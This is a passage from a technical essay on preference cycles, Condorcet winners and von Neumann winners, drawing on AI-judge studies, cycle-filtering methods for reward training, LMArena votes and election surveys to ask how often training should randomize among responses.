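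Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own weight and its own rate of random choices. The effective number of orderings, which is highest when the weights are equal, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, they predicted the results for pairs left out of the fit. The mixture usually predicted these at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

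The mixture does not explain all the results. In the eight combinations where the fit needed essentially one ordering, the choices still failed the test for a single ordering. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the effective number of orderings was 1.00, yet the excess was almost eight percentage points. The researchers also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture.

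Majority preferences are transitive whenever one fixed ranking has more than half the weight, so a mixture of several orderings need not produce a cycle. The human answers to the moral dilemmas come close to this case. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, spares doctors, executives and other high-status people, and a third has the remaining 15%. If people applied the first ordering without error, its top choice would be the Condorcet winner.

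A single ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on these dilemmas, and it resembled the most common human ordering. Training on this model's verdicts would leave out the views behind about 40% of the human choices, even though the verdicts would seem coherent. Consistent verdicts from an AI judge are therefore weak evidence that people agree. Cycles in its verdicts are also weak evidence that a population has no Condorcet winner.

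### Removing cycles from training data

Some developers treat cycles as defects and remove them before training, as Yu and colleagues do with training data for AI judges. Within each non-transitive group, their method ranks the answers by number of wins and discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking. It treats answers with equal wins as tied and discards any verdict that picked one over the other. In a simple cycle of three, all the answers have equal wins, so the method discards all the verdicts.

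The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on the data left after this cleaning, about 80% of the total, and compared it with a judge trained on the full data. Their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the data had no comparable effect, so the choice of what to remove mattered. A judge trained on transitive examples should be more transitive, but that does not make its verdicts more accurate. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test had about 650 questions, so each agreement rate has a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

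*Voting with the Graph* filters an AI judge's verdicts during the training of the language model itself. Its method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has the judge compare every pair in a group of sampled responses. A fast algorithm then ranks the responses so that few verdicts contradict the ranking, and removes the verdicts that do. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

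In a three-way cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each response has one win and one loss, so a reward based on win rates treats them equally. TCR has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it puts a first, it removes c's win over a, and the rewards become 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. This does little damage if the cycle is a random error, but if the cycle is real, TCR has replaced a correct tie with a ranking that the preferences do not support. Swamy and colleagues use the win-rate reward in self-play to reach the von Neumann winner, so TCR also removes the signal that would teach a model to mix its responses.

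The reported benefits are small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 when trained with TCR and 51.6 when trained on win rates. Scores varied by about one point between runs. When a group has no cycle, TCR removes nothing, and its normalized rewards match those from a win rate that counts ties as half a win. Any gain must therefore come from the minority of groups that contain a cycle.

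Another comparison in the paper suggests that much of the difference may be chance. HodgeRank fits one score per response by least squares. When a judge has compared every pair, this score reduces to wins minus losses, so after normalization it should give the same rewards as the win rate, except perhaps for ties. Yet HodgeRank scored 52.5, which is 0.9 points above the win-rate method and 0.4 below TCR.

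Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered preference data on a much larger scale, but by checking agreement between judges rather than searching for cycles. They collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. In the automatic stage, they accepted a pair at once if their best reward model agreed with its label, and sent most of the others to language models along with similar examples labelled by humans. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified data.

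Such a filter can still break cycles, because a reward model must disagree with at least one verdict in any cycle, and that verdict is then kept only if it has support from elsewhere. The Skywork researchers also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them back, which raised their best model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. In *Voting with the Graph*, however, reversing a random verdict in each cycle lowered the Arena-Hard score to 51.0. Reversal probably worked better for Skywork because its discarded labels had already failed a check against other judges, whereas a verdict picked at random from a cycle is often correct.

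### Errors or information

Cycles are most clearly errors when there is a right answer. City populations have a true order, so any cycle in a judge's comparisons of them must contain a mistake. But the mistakes can follow a pattern, which Chawla and colleagues call structured confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its fitted orderings and forty-first in the dominant one. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 6% overall. A model trained to reproduce this mixture of orderings would learn the mistakes in each, so evidence of several orderings is not enough reason to keep the cycles.

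The theoretical argument for TCR assumes a true order, which may not exist for matters of taste or morality. Under that assumption, a wrong verdict tends to take part in more cycles than a correct one. Simulations support this, since 85% of the verdicts that the algorithm removed were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations started from a true ranking and added random errors, so every cycle came from errors. The TCR paper acknowledges that responses may excel in different ways and produce real cycles, in which case TCR "may incorrectly filter valid preference signals".

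The benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting that loss. The human annotations that Yu and colleagues used cover only two answers per question, so they cannot contain a cycle. A cleaning method could erase every real cycle in the training data without scoring lower on such a test.

Repeating the comparisons is a more direct way to tell whether a cycle is real or an artifact. Cycles caused by random error or position bias should mostly disappear when a judge compares the same responses many times, in both orders and with several wordings. If a cycle persists, it reflects the judge's preferences, and human votes on those responses can show whether people share it. Only prompts with a cycle need repeats, so if 5% of prompts have one, repeating each of their comparisons ten more times would increase the judge's workload by half.

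Averaging verdicts also suits the von Neumann winner better than deleting them. If the extra verdicts show that a cycle was a near-tie, very little is lost whether the winner is a mix of the responses or a single one. If the cycle has large margins, deleting a verdict can lead the model to settle on a response that the judge consistently rates below another.

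## What chatbot votes and elections show

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. These votes show whether one chatbot beats all the others, not whether one response to a given prompt beats all other responses to it. Elections are even further from language models, but they provide many people's preferences over the same set of options, which the chatbot data does not.

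### A small misfit in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested whether one score per chatbot could explain 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 votes, and then kept the largest group of chatbots connected by those pairs. That left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing found the scores whose differences came closest to the observed log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The cyclic share is the fraction of the total squared log-odds that these scores leave unexplained. It is 0% when a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and 100% for a cycle of three equal majorities with the same number of votes for each pair.

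The cyclic share of the Arena votes was 4.2%. In the bootstrap simulations, noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and it produced a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). Corrected for noise, the misfit was about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. This is tiny, about the same as the misfit from a predicted win rate that is off by two percentage points for two evenly matched chatbots.

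The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both chatbots, the p-value rose to 0.06, and also including pairs with few votes raised it further. The excess over noise was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but neither the coding nor the creative-writing prompts gave a clear result on their own.

None of this shows that a Condorcet winner is missing. Xing's earlier example, in which a flaw is easy to miss in some comparisons, has a Condorcet winner even though its cyclic share is 31% with equal numbers of votes, over seven times the Arena figure. A low share does not rule out cycles either. A single cyclic triple with equal numbers of votes always has a share above a third, but a cycle among a few nearly equal chatbots adds very little to a total that comes mostly from lopsided contests.

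The data also has too many gaps. The 32 chatbots form 496 pairs, and Xing had enough votes for only 74 of them. On average, a chatbot therefore has results against fewer than five of its 31 rivals, but a Condorcet winner has to beat all 31.

### Seven sets of models, seven winners

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked for winners directly. They were designing a method that finds the best model while spending as little as possible on comparisons, and the method assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. To check the assumption, they worked out the preference matrix for seven sets of generative models, five of them from Chatbot Arena:

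| Task and source | Condorcet winner | Cycle among the other models? |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Arena | Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| Text, earlier Arena votes | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Web search, Arena | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | No |
| Questions about images, Arena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| Image generation, Arena | "Model A" (names withheld) | Yes |
| Image generation, TigerLab | Playground v2.5 | No |
| Video generation, TigerLab | Stable Video Diffusion | Yes |

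All seven sets have a Condorcet winner, although four contain a cycle and strong stochastic transitivity fails in every one. If coin flips decided each pairwise matchup, this would almost never happen, since eight models would have a Condorcet winner only 6% of the time.

The image-generation set contains a cycle that matters little. Model B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. These majorities are so slim that the cycle may well be noise, and Model A beats all three with at least 60%.

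But the researchers chose which models to include. For the first text set and the other three Arena sets used in their cost experiments, they kept only models with a known price. Llama 4 Maverick is the winner among only five text models, and it loses to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the larger LMArena dataset described below. For the remaining three sets, including the one GPT-4 wins, they kept models for which every pair had at least one comparison, so a single vote could decide a pair. They did not test whether the winners' majorities were statistically significant. The results are good evidence that a Condorcet winner is common when one model is clearly ahead, but weaker evidence that one is common among closely matched models.

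### The von Neumann winner on LMArena

Khalaf and colleagues computed the von Neumann winner from LMArena votes cast between April and July 2025. The published data has about 136,000 votes on 53 models. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes, 71% of them on English prompts. They report that the von Neumann winner for the pooled votes is a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single model is the unique solution only when it is a strict Condorcet winner, so Gemini 2.5 Pro beat each of the other 22.

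Khalaf and colleagues treat any two models that never met as tied, which could have distorted this result. Suppose models A and C have never met, but each has beaten all the others. Both then look like weak Condorcet winners, and any mixture of the two is a solution. Votes between A and C would almost certainly favour one of them and remove the need to mix. This could easily have happened in the analysis of all 53 models, because models join and leave the site at different times.

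The choice of 23 models largely avoids the problem. They form 253 pairs, with an average of about 147 votes each. And if Gemini 2.5 Pro had never met one of its rivals, the false tie would have allowed other solutions besides Gemini alone. So if the reported set is complete, the missing pairs did not create this winner. (The researchers also smoothed the data by adding a small constant to the vote counts. This pulls sparse contests towards a tie, but equal additions to both sides cannot change which model leads.)

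Gemini 2.5 Pro wins when votes from all languages are pooled, but on English prompts more voters preferred OpenAI's o4 Mini to it. On Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts, the majority favoured Gemini by enough to decide the pooled contest between the two. English-language voters on their own may therefore have a different Condorcet winner, or none.

For the five most disputed pairs of models, Khalaf and colleagues report reversal rates of 42% to 47%. These figures sound more dramatic than they are, because the rate ignores the size of each language group's majority. It is the chance that two randomly drawn votes on a pair come from language groups whose majorities prefer different models. (The paper's formula requires two different groups, but the published numbers match a calculation that allows the same group twice.) If languages with a share s of the votes favour one model and the rest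 favour the other, the rate is 2s(1 − s), which cannot exceed 50%. For o4 Mini and Gemini, English supplies 115 of the 164 votes and its majority disagrees with those of the other three languages, which gives 42%. The rate would be the same whether English-language voters preferred o4 Mini by one vote or unanimously.

Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. The pair with the highest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, has only five votes from Chinese prompts and ten from Russian ones. Even if 55% of Chinese-language voters preferred one model, the other model would win a majority of five votes 41% of the time. These pairs were also picked as the most extreme of 253, which makes it more likely that chance exaggerated their disagreement.

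Khalaf and colleagues use the differences between languages to argue for a *robust lottery*, which maximizes the win rate in the least favourable mix of groups instead of the overall average. When they allow any mix of the four languages, the lottery splits its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. So there can be a reason to randomize even when the pooled votes have a Condorcet winner. But that reason comes from a different goal, and developers who can see which language a prompt is in can instead choose the best model for each language without randomizing.

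### From winning models to winning responses

The earlier examples with three kinds of prompts and with two language groups showed that pooling can create a cycle or remove one. It can also hide many prompts that have no winner.

Suppose chatbots X, Y and Z answer every prompt. On 80% of prompts, 60% of people prefer X's answer to either of the others. On the other 20%, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by a two-thirds majority. Overall, X gets 61% of the votes against Y and 55% against Z. A leaderboard would show only these totals, which make X the Condorcet winner among the chatbots even though a fifth of prompts have no Condorcet winner among the answers.

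More votes of the same kind would not help, since each one compares only two answers to a prompt the voter wrote. Because different people write different prompts, the votes also mix differences in what people want with differences in how well the models handle each prompt. If another model wins more votes on Polish prompts, Polish speakers may want different things from an answer, or that model may write better Polish.

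Arena data is therefore reasonable evidence on how often one chatbot beats the rest. There usually seems to be one that does, which agrees with the AI-judge comparison of 20 chatbots described earlier. But the data doesn't show how often a model trained towards the von Neumann winner would have to vary its responses.

### Metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The study had no human voters and instead treated each performance metric as a voter that ranks 23 language models by their results.

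On the subject of formal logic, for example, three metrics rank three models as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

This is the three-group cycle from the opening section, with metrics in place of groups.

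The researchers searched over sets of three metrics and found such a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. This criterion is easy to meet. Twenty-three models form 1,771 triples, and three voters who rank at random would make about 98 of them cyclic. Since the researchers had several sets of metrics to try, it is surprising that six subjects had no cycle. Each cycle also involves only three of the 23 models, so another model may still be the Condorcet winner.

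In the same study, however, Gordienko and colleagues found that 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%) gave single-peaked rankings on all 57 subjects, a pattern that prevents strict majority cycles. Whether cycles look rare or almost universal in this data depends mostly on whether one examines a particular combination or searches for the worst one.

Metrics are also poor substitutes for human judgment. In the example, an average difference of 0.17 bytes in answer length counts as much as a gap of 25 percentage points in accuracy. A person who weighed accuracy, speed and length together would give the accuracy gap more weight.

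### National elections

Elections come closer to answering the population-level question, because the same people have preferences over all the options. But the data is hard to get, because most countries ask voters only for their first choice, which is not enough to work out who would win each pairwise contest.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, got around this with surveys. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems asks people after an election to rate how much they like each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and counted the pairwise majorities. Their data covers 253 elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021, with over 424,000 respondents and up to nine parties or candidates per election.

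None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a majority cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but that case is doubtful. When the researchers resampled the Peruvian respondents 10,000 times, 74% of the samples had no cycle. When they applied the survey's weights, which correct for under-represented groups of voters, Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner.

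Cycles below the winner were almost as rare. Of 8,099 triples of parties or candidates across all the elections, five were cyclic, or 0.06%.

Because the method turns ratings into rankings, it can detect only cycles that come from disagreement between people. Such disagreement is the more important source of cycles when deciding whether a population needs a mixture of answers.

Barbaro and Kurella also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found a weak Condorcet winner in every election but no strict one in the vast majority. This seems to contradict Barbaro and Kurella's own findings. Exact ties are unlikely among a thousand or more respondents, so the two studies probably used different standards for when one party beats another. On either study's findings, the von Neumann winner would almost never have to randomize, because always choosing a weak Condorcet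 winner is a solution of the game.

### Why close elections still have winners

Many of these elections were close, which is when one would expect cycles. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results flipped while D66 kept its lead over GroenLinks, the three parties would form a cycle.

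Barbaro and Kurella explain why this hardly ever happens in resampled data. Both reversals have to come from the same pool of people, and the only ranking that helps with both is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking. Adding people with other rankings helps with one reversal at most, and often works against the other.

The triangle inequality from the discussion of human judges turns this into a general limit. Suppose there are no ties, and a cycle requires a majority for y over x and a majority for x over m. If only a share s of people rank the options y, x, m, then

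P(y ≻ x) + P(x ≻ m) ≤ 1 + s.

If s = 5%, the two majorities average at most 52.5%. So if m is a middle option that few people rank last, any cycle through it includes at least one narrow majority. This holds even if preferences are not perfectly single-peaked. In the Dutch case, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, and fewer than 20% ranked D66 last.

In the German election of 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. This margin was so narrow that the Social Democrats became the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the resamples, but every resample had a Condorcet winner and no cycles.

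Barbaro and Kurella point to ideology to explain why so few people rank the middle option last. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on a left–right scale. In their statistical model, ideological distance alone accounts for only about 51% of the variation in ratings, and differences between individuals and between elections bring the total to 83%. Black's theorem cannot explain why nearly every election had a winner, because politics in these countries was not one-dimensional. In 83% of elections, two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe the ratings.

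### Ranked ballots and the known exceptions

Some places do ask voters to rank the candidates, so researchers can count actual ballots. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new voting rule, tests it on several large collections. The 538 American elections in it are nearly three times as many as the 182 in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023). The table sets its counts beside the survey results:

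| Source | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| National election surveys, 59 countries | 253 | 1 (0.4%), or none after weighting |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 26.4% |

The last row stands out because 26% of its polls had no Condorcet winner. These polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, where groups can set up a ranked vote on any topic. Those that did have a winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Small electorates and long lists of options both make a winner less likely, as the probability models predicted, and ties probably explain part of the figure too. Even so, 26% is well below the rate for random rankings, which would leave over 40% of polls without a winner with nine options and a group of that size.

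Polls and elections with no Condorcet winner are rare enough that researchers write papers about single cases. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) reported a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs, and noted that earlier research had found no example in a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella found only two likely cases in the literature on national elections, the Danish election of 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016.

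Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often cycles occur, because a cycle is more interesting to publish than its absence. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the studies then available, which covered 265 elections, and concluded that the question was "still unsettled". Most of those studies had looked at only a few elections each. The newer counts deserve more weight because they include whole collections of elections, whether or not anything unusual happened in them.

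### Winners that exist but lose

In elections, voting rules fail to elect an existing Condorcet winner more often than a Condorcet winner fails to exist. *BallotRank* discusses two American elections in which the ranked-choice count elected someone other than the Condorcet winner. In one, the mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten each rival head to head but lost.

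Barbaro and Kurella applied the Borda rule to each election in their data and found that its winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases. Reward models tend to follow the Borda order. So if people's preferences among responses resembled their preferences among parties, an ideally trained reward model would fail to rank a Condorcet winner first on about one prompt in fifteen, while fewer than one prompt in 200 would have no Condorcet winner. Most of the von Neumann winner's advantage over the reward model would then come from choosing Condorcet winners that the reward model misses, rather than from randomizing.

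### From parties to responses

The election results carry over best to questions of opinion. When people ask a language model about a contested political issue, the possible answers probably differ along the same few dimensions as parties do, and people's preferences among them should have a similar structure. Randomizing among answers is also most appealing for these questions, because minorities have different preferences to protect. The elections suggest that even for these questions, the population's von Neumann winner would nearly always be a single answer.

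A Condorcet winner need not be the most popular first choice. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010, 2017 and 2021 with between 7% and 15% of the vote, because most supporters of other parties preferred it to parties on the opposite side of the political spectrum from their own. A model trained towards the von Neumann winner would likewise tend to give a compromise that few people like best. It would also never give an answer with loyal but limited support. In the German election of 2017, the far-right AfD won 12.5% of the vote and came third in seats, yet it lost every pairwise contest.

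Elections also have few parties, and those parties have reasons to differ from each other, whereas many of a language model's responses differ only in wording, length or format. Nobody has shown that preferences about such differences follow anything like a left-right spectrum, so cycles among similar responses could be much more common than cycles among parties, though they would also matter less.

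The number of voters differs even more. The national surveys average well over a thousand respondents per election, while most prompts in preference datasets have far fewer judgments than even the small online polls had ballots. If the polls are a guide, a developer who computed a separate von Neumann winner from each prompt's few votes could find no Condorcet winner on a quarter of prompts or more, regardless of what the whole population prefers.
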